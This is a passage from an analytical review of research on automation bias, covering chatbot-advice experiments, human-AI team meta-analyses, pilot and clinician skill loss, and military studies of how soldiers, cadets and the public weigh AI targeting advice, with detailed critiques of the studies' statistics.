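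The figure of 79.8 per cent therefore overstates how often the chatbot caused a wrong answer, since many of the people who followed it would probably have reached the same tempting answer alone. It also does not measure how much thought they gave to the advice, because Shaw and Nave count anyone who gave the chatbot's wrong answer as having surrendered, including people who read the explanation carefully and found it convincing. Participants may also have had good reason to expect right answers, since chatbots usually solve well-known puzzles, and the first two experiments gave no feedback that could have corrected this expectation.

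Access to the chatbot raised average confidence from 65.3 to 77.0 on a 100-point scale. Confidence did not fall significantly among people who happened to receive more wrong answers from it, so a supervisor who asked them how sure they were would have learned little about whether the chatbot had misled them.

In the second experiment, 228 of 485 people had 30 seconds for each puzzle. They followed wrong advice 72.3 per cent of the time, compared with 74.6 per cent for people without a time limit. They followed right advice less often, 67.4 per cent against 80.3 per cent, and solved fewer puzzles overall. Shaw and Nave counted running out of time as a wrong answer, which may explain part of the decline.

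Across all three experiments combined, however, time pressure roughly tripled the odds that people followed a wrong answer instead of correctly overriding it. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.03 to 9.88, so the effect could be negligible or very large. These experiments do not settle whether a deadline makes people more likely to accept bad advice, but people with a deadline solved fewer puzzles.

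Doctors can make similar mistakes with chatbots. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians who used a language model for diagnosis showed significant automation bias when the model was wrong.

### Pooled results

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) pooled 18 experiments on the effects of having machines take over more of a task. According to Johnson's (2025) summary, higher degrees of automation can improve routine performance and reduce workload, but they weaken people's awareness of the situation and their ability to recover from a failure. These results match the predictions of the trade-off model, although Wickens, who defends that model, co-wrote the meta-analysis.

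Automation does not always reduce workload. The students in Skitka's study found the task equally difficult with and without the aid, and the aid did not improve their tracking. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe mixed findings for drivers, with some studies showing about the same workload in partially automated driving as in manual driving.

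Jamieson and Skraaning accept that Onnasch and colleagues chose their studies by reasonable criteria, but they have doubts about predicting performance in complex systems, including from these data. They would rather derive design principles from observing the systems themselves. If they are right, the meta-analysis is grounds to expect that recovery generally gets harder as automation increases, but it can't be used to estimate how much harder it will be at a particular console.

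Another group of studies compares the performance of a person and an AI system working together with that of the better of the two alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 300 results from over 100 experiments. On average, the combinations performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). If scores follow a bell curve, the average combination would rank at about the 41st percentile of the better performer's scores.

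Combining people with the AI produced gains where people alone did better than the AI, and losses where the AI alone did better. The losses agree with the prediction that a human check tends to make a highly accurate aid less accurate.

But this is a demanding comparison, because a combination can improve greatly on the person alone and still fall short of the AI. The higher of the two measured scores in each experiment also tends to be inflated by chance, so part of the shortfall may be a statistical artefact. In air defence, where commanders may not want a machine to decide alone however accurate it is, the comparison with an unaided operator may be more useful.

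*AutoAnalysis* (2026) repeats the comparison with newer studies. AI agents found and screened the papers and extracted the results, following a preregistered protocol with little human involvement. The estimated shortfall is 0.35 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.52. The difference from the earlier estimate may reflect better AI systems, since Vaccaro and colleagues found losses where the AI was stronger than the person. But the two intervals overlap widely, so the difference could be due to chance. Any mistakes the agents made in reading papers could also affect the estimate.

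### Loss of skill

These experiments measured how people performed while they had an aid available. Testing Bainbridge's argument that skills fade requires studies of what people can do without an aid after months or years of using one.

Stephen Casner, a research psychologist at NASA's Ames Research Center, used simulator tests to examine airline pilots' manual and cognitive skills. According to Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots' Performance* (2014), pilots who rely too much on cockpit automation can lose the critical thinking needed to adapt to unexpected situations. This may be harder for an instructor to detect than poor control, which shows in a rough landing, because the instructor has to create an unusual problem to see how a pilot reasons.

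A before-and-after study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined endoscopists at several centres who had used AI during colonoscopies. Shaw and Nave cite it as evidence that repeatedly deferring to an algorithm can make doctors worse at diagnosis when they work without it.

The colonoscopy study was observational, so it is weaker evidence of cause than a simulator test, in which every pilot can face the same flight and the same failure. The mix of patients, staffing, equipment and the number of procedures each doctor performed may all have changed between the two periods. Once AI was available, doctors may also have chosen which patients to examine without it, so the unaided cases before and after its introduction may not be comparable. Even if skill did decline, the study would not show that deference caused the decline.

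Simulator tests can also leave cause and effect unclear. If pilots who rely heavily on automation reason less well in an emergency, reliance may have weakened their reasoning, or pilots with weaker reasoning may rely on automation more. A stronger study would randomly assign which pilots or clinics get an automated aid first, then test everyone without it at regular intervals.

### How far the results apply to real work

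Professional pilots and radiologists also followed wrong advice, so inexperience alone does not explain the students' errors. The most experienced radiologists, however, resisted it much better than the others. Trained operators may therefore make fewer commission errors than students, but the evidence gives little reason to expect almost none.

The failure rates in these experiments are harder to relate to real work. The aid in Skitka's experiment failed on 12 per cent of events, the suggestions to radiologists were wrong in 30 per cent of the test cases, and the chatbot was wrong about half the time. Researchers need frequent failures to collect enough data in a short session, but few organisations would keep using an aid that failed so often.

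Frequent aid failures in experiments can distort the results in two directions. They can raise the overall error rate. Skitka's students made about four commission errors per 100 events, but operators who always followed an aid that gave wrong advice once in 1,000 decisions would make only one such error per 1,000. Frequent failures also give people more reason to stay alert, so the experiments may underestimate how often operators miss a rare failure.

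Short laboratory sessions also make it harder to apply these findings to working operators. In the 1993 experiments, differences in detection appeared after about 20 minutes, so complacency does not need months to develop. But no laboratory participant has used an aid for a year. Operators who go that long without seeing an aid fail could become less watchful than students, and having a year to learn which outputs to distrust could make them more selective.

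Low stakes probably exaggerate some errors. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people who earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned at once whether they had been right, overrode 42.3 per cent of the wrong answers. People who received neither the rewards nor the feedback overrode 20.0 per cent. The experiment combined money with feedback, so it does not show which of them mattered. An air-defence crew has far stronger motives to be right, but may never learn whether an aircraft it let pass was hostile.

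Skitka's students also knew that their gauges were perfect. Real instruments fail too, so an operator who sees a conflict between the aid and a gauge may reasonably believe the aid. Errors are easy to count in the laboratory, but participants don't face the difficulty of deciding which source is wrong.

*Black Box Warning* cites a study from medical practice in which automated electrocardiogram readings wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in about a quarter of cases, far below the rates for Skitka's students or Shaw and Nave's chatbot users, but 10 per cent of cases led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and anticoagulants.

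## Simulator studies of military operators and military tasks

Much of the research on military aids used students, who searched photographs for hidden soldiers or played a soldier in a video game. Other studies used serving pilots and soldiers, but usually in small numbers. In both kinds of study, each person makes many decisions with an imperfect aid, so researchers can estimate error rates, which they cannot do from a one-off judgement in a survey.

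### Spotting a hidden soldier

For *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, Dzindolet and colleagues showed 91 college students 226 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post in Oklahoma, and asked whether each slide contained a camouflaged soldier. Some students worked alone, and the others had an aid that was right about 90, 75 or 60 per cent of the time. Misuse was more common than disuse at all three levels of reliability, with average rates of 27 and 13 per cent.

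Which error is more common depends on the aid's reliability as well as on those rates. If students answered wrongly on 27 per cent of the slides where the aid was wrong (misuse) and 13 per cent of those where it was right (disuse), whatever its reliability, an aid that was right 90 per cent of the time would leave about 6 misuse errors and 26 disuse errors over the 226 slides. Disuse errors would outnumber misuse errors because the aid would be right nine times as often as it was wrong. At 60 per cent reliability, there would be about 24 misuse errors and 18 disuse errors. A commander who heard only that misuse was twice as common could therefore choose the wrong remedy for a reliable aid.

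On the same assumption, students with the best aid would be right about 86 per cent of the time, less often than if they had just copied its answers. Students with the worst aid would be right about 81 per cent of the time, far more often than the aid's own 60 per cent. But students would have made some of the misuse errors without the aid, since a student working alone may also miss a soldier hidden well enough for the aid to miss.

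Dzindolet and colleagues found almost the opposite problem in *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), which used the same kind of slides and again tested students. The students at first considered the aid trustworthy, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted even a reliable aid, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation increased trust and reliance even when the aid didn't deserve them. The results fit Lee and See's expectation that trust based only on a machine's record will be volatile, but they also mean that an explanation can replace too little trust with too much.

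### Telling people how reliable the aid is

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and reliance on an automated combat identification system*, simulated the type of aid that interrogates a target but may get no reply, which leaves the target's identity ambiguous. They wanted to know whether people who knew how often the aid was right would rely on it more appropriately.

Researchers used signal detection theory to assess whether people fired appropriately. The theory distinguishes *sensitivity*, which is how well a person tells enemies from friends, from *response bias*, which is how readily the person fires, regardless of sensitivity. Researchers calculate both from the share of enemies and the share of friends that the person fires on.

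The theory also gives the best possible bias. Suppose a soldier compares how likely the target's appearance would be if it were an enemy with how likely it would be if it were a friend. The soldier should fire when that ratio exceeds a threshold:

**threshold = (chance of a friend ÷ chance of an enemy) × (harm of firing on a friend ÷ harm of sparing an enemy)**

In the following invented example, half of all targets are enemies, enemies never reply, and the target has stayed silent.

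| Friends whose transponders reply | Chance that a silent target is an enemy | Threshold if both errors are equally harmful | Threshold if firing on a friend is five times as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 75% | 80% | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 90% | 91% | 0.1 | 0.5 |

When the threshold is above 1, the target's appearance must favour "enemy" before the soldier fires. Silence alone therefore does not justify firing in the top two rows of the last column, even though the target is probably hostile. A soldier who fires below the threshold is relying too much on the silence, and one who holds fire above it is relying too little.

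Participants in Wang and colleagues' experiment struggled to estimate how reliable the aid was. Those who thought it was more reliable trusted it more, and those who trusted it more relied on it more, but the direct link between belief and reliance was weak. When the researchers told them the true reliability, their trust and reliance became appropriate.

This would be harder for an army than for the researchers, who set the aid's reliability themselves. In the field, the chance that a silent target is hostile depends on how many of the targets are enemies. If only one target in ten is an enemy and 75 per cent of friends reply, that chance falls from 80 to 31 per cent.

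In a later experiment by the same group, Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson compared ways of displaying reliability. A symbol that dimmed and broke up as reliability fell improved participants' sensitivity. Showing the reliability and the identification in one display produced more appropriate reliance than showing them separately.

### Soldiers with an aid that favours one answer

In *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System*, Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson (2017) tested soldiers using a system that highlighted possible targets without labelling them as friend or enemy. In some conditions the system was more likely to highlight enemies than friends, or the reverse, so a highlight could suggest which side a target was on. The soldiers detected targets better with the system than without it, especially at night. Their readiness to call a highlighted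 target hostile shifted with the system's bias, as it should, but by less than is optimal in theory.

Soldiers' expectations can also affect whom they report as hostile. Famewo, Zobarich and Bruyn Martin (2008) had 28 Canadian Forces reservists patrol a simulated village without an aid. When the briefing warned of a threat, the reservists were more likely to report hostile contacts but no better at finding real ones. They also identified slightly more friends and neutrals as hostile, although this effect was marginal. When a transponder gives no reply, the soldier may therefore already be inclined to see an enemy.

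An aid can go further and direct the soldier to shoot. In *To Shoot or Not to Shoot?*, Army participants received firing directives about 54 targets and had 20 seconds to respond to each. The researchers warned them that a directive might be wrong and that the decision was theirs. Accuracy, situation awareness and reported workload were all lower when the directives came from a computer than when they came from a human. The less experienced participants ignored every directive. Following wrong directives and ignoring right ones both lower accuracy, so the average doesn't show which error caused the difference.

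### Organising the information or recommending the decision

Command-and-control experiments test the trade-off model more directly. The model predicts that an aid that recommends an action will do more harm when it fails than one that only organises data. In *Effects of imperfect automation on decision making in a simulated command and control task* (2007), Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman had 18 participants decide which friendly unit should engage which enemy target. They compared an aid that organised information with three decision aids, each at 80 and 60 per cent reliability, and with manual performance.

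Participants decided faster with correct automation than they did manually, but they were less accurate when the automation was wrong. At 80 per cent reliability, this loss of accuracy was greater with all three decision aids than with the information aid. At 60 per cent, it occurred with both kinds of aid. The results at the higher reliability support the trade-off model, though a sample of eighteen people is weak evidence for a rule about command posts.

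An aid can improve accuracy overall even if people do worse on the trials where it fails. Suppose an aid raises accuracy by 5 percentage points when it is right and lowers it by 15 when it is wrong. Average accuracy would rise by 1 point if the aid were right 80 per cent of the time, but fall by 3 points if it were right 60 per cent of the time. A full comparison would also have to include the faster decisions, since a good engagement decision that comes too late may be worth nothing.

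*Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (2007) uses this line of research to advise the US Army on design. The paper recommends that designers automate decisions only moderately unless reliability is 100 per cent, but allows them to automate information heavily. Since no aid used in combat is perfectly reliable, this in effect rules out highly automated decision aids. That seems too strict where the alternative is a person with seconds to integrate several sensors. An information aid can also mislead if its data are wrong.

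Experience with the task may give operators some protection against bad automated advice. Fan, Oh and colleagues (2008) studied 60 command-and-control teams, each with a human operator and two software agents, in *The influence of agent reliability on trust in human-agent collaboration*. Experienced operators accepted fewer of the agents' inappropriate recommendations than inexperienced ones. Knowing the agents' reliability also affected how well operators corrected them, which agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding on an identification aid for a single soldier.

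### When an aid is worse than nothing

According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect*, people may continue to depend on automated advice when its reliability falls below around 75 per cent, even if they would perform better by ignoring it.

No single reliability threshold can hold for every task. Copying an aid that is right 70 per cent of the time helps someone who is right 60 per cent of the time alone, but makes someone who is right 90 per cent of the time much less accurate. In principle, even a weak aid can help the more accurate person if its errors are independent of theirs and they give its advice only a little weight. Worse performance with an aid than without one therefore suggests that people are giving its advice too much weight, or that using it takes time from something else.

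An alarm's effect on operators depends on the kind of errors it makes as well as the number. Suppose two radar alarms are equally accurate overall, but one often sounds for harmless aircraft and the other often stays silent for hostile ones. Crews will learn to respond less to the first alarm and to stop assuming that the second one's silence means there is no threat. Dixon and Wickens (2006) found that these two effects were relatively independent. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) found that frequent false alarms harmed performance on the automated task itself, while frequent misses did more harm to the operator's other work because the operator had to keep looking at the raw data.

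Such side effects become more serious when one person controls several machines. Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) had 12 participants control one, two or four simulated drones during a search for targets. The participants flew manually, approved each of the automation's proposals before it acted, or let it act unless they vetoed. The decision aid was always right for half the participants and right 95 per cent of the time for the other half, who did not know that it would err. Requiring approval had some clear performance advantages over manual control and the veto arrangement. Because only six people used each version of the aid, the experiment provided little evidence of how the 5 per cent of errors affected performance.

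### Seventeen Army aviators

The 17 aviators whose trust scores did not predict their use of automation were all on active duty, with an average of about 2,200 flight hours. Their four trials each at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory gave 68 chances to hand over each task unprompted, and Ranes and colleagues recorded the following:

| Task | Trials in which aviators handed it over unprompted | Share of the 68 trials |
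|---|---|---|
| Resource management | 59 | 87% |
| Target tracking | 51 | 75% |
| Communications | 25 | 37% |
| System monitoring | 24 | 35% |

Resource management and tracking need constant small adjustments, so they are natural candidates for automation. An aviator deciding what to hand over may have thought more about which task took up their time than about which machine to trust.

Task scores rose by about one point for every additional 10 per cent of the time that automation was on. This doesn't establish how much the automation helped, because the aviators chose when to use it. Automation was available in every trial, so the study does not show whether anyone performed worse with it than without it. Using it more did not make the work feel easier, possibly because the aviators kept monitoring the tasks they had handed over.

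The researchers set the automation's reliability at "70 per cent" or "90 per cent" by adjusting how quickly it responded and how closely it kept each task within bounds. At 70 per cent, pilots had a slower or less precise assistant, not one that gave a false label three times in ten. The trials therefore measured willingness to hand over work, and provide little evidence on whether pilots catch wrong advice.

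This may also be why the aviators used both versions about equally. Ranes and colleagues suggest that both were good enough for people managing four tasks. In another experiment, with a task closer to targeting, 22 operators of unmanned aircraft worked with a target-identification system of either high or low reliability. Even here, the difference in reliability did not produce the gap in trust that the researchers intended.

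More of the aviators' total use of automation came from switching it on by choice than from accepting a prompt. Ranes and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people keep using a machine for longer when they are in control of it. The timing of the prompts could also explain the difference. Prompts appeared only after performance had dropped, so automation that began with one would often have had less of the five-minute trial left to run.

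The small sample of seventeen is less of a problem for comparisons within each person, such as which tasks they handed over, because these draw on four tasks in each of 68 trials. One such finding is that aviators followed prompts more often under heavy workload, although its statistical support weakened (from p < 0.001 to p = 0.036) when the researchers used a method suited to sparse data.

Comparisons between people are much less reliable. Those who played video games for 5 to 15 hours a week scored nearly six points higher than those who played less, but there were only two of them. The finding of no link between trust and use also rests on comparing one aviator with another. Wang and colleagues did find such a link, and they measured reliance by decisions to fire on particular targets, which is a finer measure than time spent with automation switched on.

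### One faulty drone among four

When one of several drones develops a fault, its operator has to decide whether to doubt the rest. Earlier laboratory research had described a *pull-down effect*, in which one unreliable machine lowers trust in the others. In *Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?*, Lyons, Mator and colleagues tested for this effect in thirteen serving and retired fighter pilots with experience of aircraft such as the F-16 and F-35.

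*Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes an experiment in which each pilot flew six scenarios in an immersive cockpit simulator. In each scenario the pilot monitored four drones, reported any odd behaviour and chose one drone to strike a ground target. One drone misbehaved in four of the scenarios and none did in the other two, so 4 of the 24 drones each pilot monitored, or about 17 per cent, were faulty.

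The faulty drone did not significantly reduce the pilots' trust in the other drones. It added to their workload, and pilots reported less workload when they trusted a drone more. The researchers had also tried to help pilots judge the drones separately by giving them different names and suggesting that their capabilities differed, but this had no significant effect. Lyons thought the scenarios might not have given pilots enough reason to care about the differences between drones.

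With thirteen pilots, the study could easily have missed a real effect. If each pilot supplies one before-and-after difference in trust, a study of this size has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of about 0.85 standard deviations, and would usually miss a moderate pull-down effect. Lyons called for replication with other samples and in other settings. Because the study's comparison is with the reliable drones and not with a pilot flying alone, it doesn't show whether the drones improved the mission.

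The difference from earlier laboratory results could be due to the pilots' experience, but the simulator and the mission were also different. *Leading the Convoy* directly compared 29 members of special operations forces with 126 students on a task in which human and automated advice conflicted. The soldiers' average age was 38 and the students' was 19, so a difference between the groups could be due to age as easily as to military experience.

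It is sometimes right to trust the other machines less after one fails. In the pilots' scenarios only one drone was faulty, so judging each drone separately was correct. But real drones of one type may run the same software and share its defects. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the fleet has a shared defect that makes each drone fail on half its tasks, and that each drone otherwise fails on 2 per cent. Before the flight, each drone has about a 7 per cent chance of failing its next task. After a pilot sees one drone fail, the chance for each of the others rises to about 37 per cent. A pilot who still trusted the others as much as before would be making a serious error, even if those drones had shown no sign of a fault.

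## Targeting decisions by cadets, soldiers and the public in survey experiments

Simulators limited many of these studies to a few dozen trained operators. An online survey can reach thousands of people, and researchers can randomly vary whether the same advice appears to come from a machine or a person. Participants look at a picture of a target or read about one, and nobody is harmed if they choose wrongly. Some surveys on military targeting find that people rely too much on AI, while others find that they rely too little. Much of this apparent contradiction comes from differences in what the researchers counted as an error.

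### A friend-or-foe task in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: the United States, Britain, France, Russia, Sweden, Australia, China, Japan and South Korea. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They practised on five aircraft, with feedback, and then identified ten more in test rounds, where they had 10 or 7 seconds and part of the aircraft was hidden. The last five test rounds were harder than the first five.

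In eight of the nine conditions, participants gave a first answer, received advice from a "team member", which was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then keep or change their answer. In the ninth, they received no advice and their first answer stood. The adviser either had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, so the extensively tested adviser was right no more often than the other one.

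Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew almost nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to rely on it too much, and people who knew a lot to rely on it appropriately. They compared this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which slight knowledge makes people overconfident. They combined each participant's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into an index from 0 to 1. The estimated chance that a participant would switch answers after AI advice was 20 per cent at the bottom of the index, peaked at 25 per cent and fell to 16 per cent at the top.

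This curve shows how often people switched their answers. Half the advice was right, and the curve counts people who corrected a mistake the same as people who abandoned a right answer, so it doesn't measure errors. A further analysis comes closer to measuring calibration. Among participants with low practice scores, the share of these switches that corrected a mistake rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as their AI background increased.

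The curve is also poorly supported at the high end of the index. Only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both AI quiz questions fully correctly, and the highest index score in the summary statistics is 0.86. The published coefficients give a switching rate of 16 per cent only at a score of 1, which nobody reached. At 0.86 they give about 19 per cent, hardly different from the 20 per cent at the low end. The fitted curve peaks at about 0.42, well above the average score of 0.23, although the raw averages peak nearer the middle of the sample. The evidence that people switch more once they know a little about AI is therefore stronger than the evidence that experts switch less than novices.

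Many participants could barely do the task. The average practice score was 2.65 aircraft out of five, when guessing would give 2.5. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking the advice, and those who got every practice answer wrong switched more often after AI advice (over 25 per cent of the time) than those with perfect scores (18 per cent).

Even so, participants often kept their first answer when the adviser disagreed. The advice was right at random half the time, so it contradicted about half of all first answers, however skilled the participants were. They switched in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice, which means they gave way in at most about 46 per cent of disagreements, and in fewer if they sometimes abandoned an answer the adviser had confirmed. Among extensively tested advisers, they switched most often for the human analyst, but among advisers still in testing, they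 switched more often for the AI.

### West Point cadets and the public

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) ran the same experiment in May 2025 with cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who will become Army officers. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey. They compared the cadets with the 702 members of the original 2022 public sample who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

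The researchers measured errors in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice. They counted switching to wrong advice as automation bias and rejecting correct advice as algorithm aversion.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Trials analysed | 1,592 | 516 |
| Automation bias | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Algorithm aversion | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |

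On these figures, wrong advice misled cadets less than half as often as it misled the public, and both groups showed aversion much more often than bias. The difference between cadets and the public holds up when checked, although the percentages understate how often people were misled. The finding about aversion depends on counting harmless decisions as aversion.

### What the West Point percentages count

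Kahn and colleagues say they selected rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. Each participant had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so there should have been about 1,560 easier rounds with AI advice for the public and 524 for the cadets. The AI would have contradicted the first answer in about half of these, or 780 and 262. The published totals of 1,592 and 516 are about twice as large, and are close to the totals for all easier rounds with AI advice.

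The aversion counts confirm this. If half the advice was right, the public received right advice about 796 times and the cadets about 258 times. If the aversion counts, 718 for the public and 229 for the cadets, covered only participants who first gave a wrong answer and then rejected the right one, this would have happened in about nine of every ten of these trials. But in practice the public had been right 52 per cent of the time and the cadets 77 per cent, so the counts must include people who identified the aircraft correctly, saw that the AI agreed, and kept their answer.

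Presumably the opposite mistake also occurs. If a participant gave a wrong answer, received the same wrong answer from the AI and kept it, they would count as having correctly rejected bad advice.

Rough corrections are possible from the published numbers, assuming that half the advice was right and that first answers in the easier rounds were as accurate as during practice.

| Outcome | Public | Cadets |
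|---|---|---|
| Switched to wrong advice, as a share of all trials with AI advice (published) | 9% | 4% |
| The same, as a share of trials with wrong advice | 18% | 8% |
| The same, as a share of trials where wrong advice contradicted a right answer | 35% | 10% |
| Kept a wrong answer against right advice, as a share of all trials with AI advice | 19% | 6% |

Besides 9.0 and 3.9 per cent, Kahn and colleagues report rates of 18.2 and 8.3 per cent from a regression that adjusts for differences between the groups. As the second row shows, these rates are roughly double because the regression used only trials with wrong advice, which halved the number of trials in the denominator. The adjustment itself changed little.

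The third row is the best measure of how often the AI misled people, because wrong advice can only mislead someone whose first answer was right. The cadets look even better on this measure, giving up a right answer about one time in ten, compared with about one time in three for the public.

On the corrected figures, the groups no longer look equally averse to the AI's advice. Cadets gave more right first answers, so the AI confirmed more of them, and the original coding counted each confirmation as aversion. Without those cases, cadets kept a wrong answer against right advice about a third as often as the public. This does not show that cadets were more open to correction, since they also had fewer wrong answers to correct. The estimate also depends on how accurate cadets' first answers were in the test rounds. If only 70 per cent were right, the rate at which cadets kept a wrong answer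 against right advice would rise from 6 to 9 per cent.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that aversion was much more common than bias among both cadets and the public. For cadets, the published counts are 229 cases of aversion and 20 of bias, but the corrected estimate is about 30 to 20. These numbers are too small and uncertain to show which error was more common. Among the public, aversion was probably still more common, with about 300 cases to 143 of bias.

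Even those cases may be mislabelled, because an AI that is right only half the time is unlikely to be better than the participant's own judgement. A cadet who was right 77 per cent of the time would have done best to ignore it.

The participants were given only the phrase "extensive testing and training", not the aid's accuracy. If friends and enemies are equally common and the person and the aid err independently, the person should defer to the aid whenever it is more accurate than they are. A cadet who took the phrase to mean 90 per cent accuracy should therefore have switched at every disagreement, while one who took it to mean 70 per cent should never have switched. Without knowing how participants interpreted the phrase, the experiment cannot show whether their reliance matched their beliefs about the aid.

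The same problem affects the finding that cadets were better calibrated than the public. Cadets switched 8.5 per cent of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. The public barely distinguished between the two (11.7 and 11.4 per cent). Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that cadets match their confidence to a system's quality. Cadets responded sensibly to the description, but it did not predict who was right. The result therefore shows that they used the description, but does not show that they would recognise an unreliable aid from its performance.

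The paper's overall switching rates are also inconsistent. Its summary tables give 23 per cent for the public and 14 per cent for cadets, but its text gives 11.6 and 6.5 per cent. The lower figures may include only switches towards the advised answer. If so, about half of all switches were away from an answer the adviser had just confirmed, which would suggest a lot of guessing.

### Whether training explains the cadets' results

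West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and Kahn and colleagues suggest that this helped them but acknowledge that they can't prove it. Their regression is evidence against one version of this explanation, because a participant's AI background had almost no relationship with following wrong advice when other differences were held constant. But the model had no squared term, so it did not test for a curved relationship like the one in the original study.

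The difference between the groups is also less certain than it appears in the first comparison, which treated every trial as independent although each person contributed several. The regression allows for this, and estimates that cadets' odds of following wrong advice were 39 per cent of the public's, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 19 to 81 per cent. Cadets probably did better, but the advantage could be modest.

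A simpler explanation is that cadets could tell the aircraft apart and most of the public could not. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but these came from five two-choice questions, which measure skill poorly. Guessing alone would have produced a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, and the public's was 25, so about three-quarters of the variation in the public's scores was luck. Adjusting for such a noisy measure leaves much of any real difference in skill unaccounted for.

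The groups also differed in other ways. The cadets all attended an American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. Women completed 28 per cent of the cadets' trials and 57 per cent of the public's. The surveys were also three years apart, in 2022 and 2025, and AI tools became much more widely used in between. Kahn and colleagues argue that the comparison is still fair because identifying aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology. That is a good reason to expect similar identification skill in both years, but people's reactions to the words "AI algorithm" may have changed considerably.

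Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) overstates the evidence, because the study did not compare trained cadets with untrained ones. Horowitz told Defense One that the results suggest such training could be effective, but that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The cadets had also not yet served as officers or worked with a targeting aid under pressure.

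### Strike approvals by Israeli military personnel

For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, researchers replicated the interface and functions of an AI system used in military targeting. They tested the replica in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, evidently describes the same research, which he carried out with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the aid, especially if the strike would cause high collateral damage. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

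Shereshevsky gives the direction of this difference but not its size. In samples this large, even a small difference can be statistically significant. If each experiment had about 1,000 people, split evenly between the two sources, and each person made one decision, a gap of about six percentage points would be significant. A gap that small would matter much less to a commander than a gap of thirty points.

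Showing participants more detail about the target reduced the aversion, according to the abstract, although Shereshevsky says that it eliminated the gap between the sources. A reader's comment under Schneier's post suggests that only the second experiment included the underlying source data. If so, comparing the two experiments is not a randomised test of explanations, because their participants may have differed in other ways.

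A smaller gap doesn't mean better decisions, either. People who see the evidence may judge each strike on its merits, so the source matters less. But they may also approve more of the AI's bad recommendations, as students in Dzindolet's study relied more on an aid after an explanation, even when that reliance was unwarranted. To distinguish between these possibilities, researchers would need to know which strikes participants should have refused.

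For the same reason, the experiments cannot rule out over-reliance. In a hypothetical example, soldiers review 100 strike recommendations, of which 30 are wrong. They approve 90 when the recommendations come from an officer and 80 when the same ones come from an AI. The soldiers show aversion to the AI relative to the officer, but they rely too much on both, because they approve at least 10 wrong strikes recommended by the AI and at least 20 recommended by the officer.

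The gap may be reasonable, because a soldier with good reason to think the AI less accurate than an intelligence officer should approve fewer of its strikes. The larger gap at high collateral damage could arise even if soldiers' opinion of the AI does not worsen as the stakes rise. Suppose a soldier thinks that an officer's information is right 95 per cent of the time and an AI's 90 per cent. If the soldier requires 80 per cent certainty for a strike that endangers few civilians, both sources meet the threshold. If the soldier requires 93 per cent for a strike that endangers many, only the officer's information does.

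The experiments provide some evidence against the fear, described by the Australian Army Research Centre, that personnel will take less care if they can blame a machine when things go wrong. If that were the main influence on these soldiers, they should have approved more strikes when the information came from an AI, but they approved fewer. However, nobody was going to investigate their survey answers, so they had little reason to look for something to blame.

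### Deference to random advice, and stated trust

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024), participants in a simulated drone-strike task decided whether a target was an enemy or a civilian and whether to kill. An artificial agent then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell.

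This is good evidence that people can give random advice too much weight in a decision about killing. It doesn't show that they defer more to machines than to people, because the agent was always artificial, and a human adviser who disagreed as often might have changed as many minds. The participants also weren't experienced drone crews, and they had to judge targets under considerable uncertainty.

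Other researchers ask military personnel directly what they think of AI. In a *conjoint experiment*, people judge descriptions whose features vary at random, which shows how much each feature affects their opinion. *AI, Trust, and the War Room* (Lushenko, 2025) used this method in the US military. Kahn and colleagues cite that work and an earlier study of cadets as evidence that some military samples trust AI in theory but have a "conservative understanding of the appropriate use and oversight of AI".

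In the West Point survey, stated trust again predicted reliance poorly. Cadets and the public had almost the same average score on a scale of trust in AI (0.61 and 0.59), but wrong advice misled the cadets much less often. In the regression, trust scores did not predict who followed the wrong advice.

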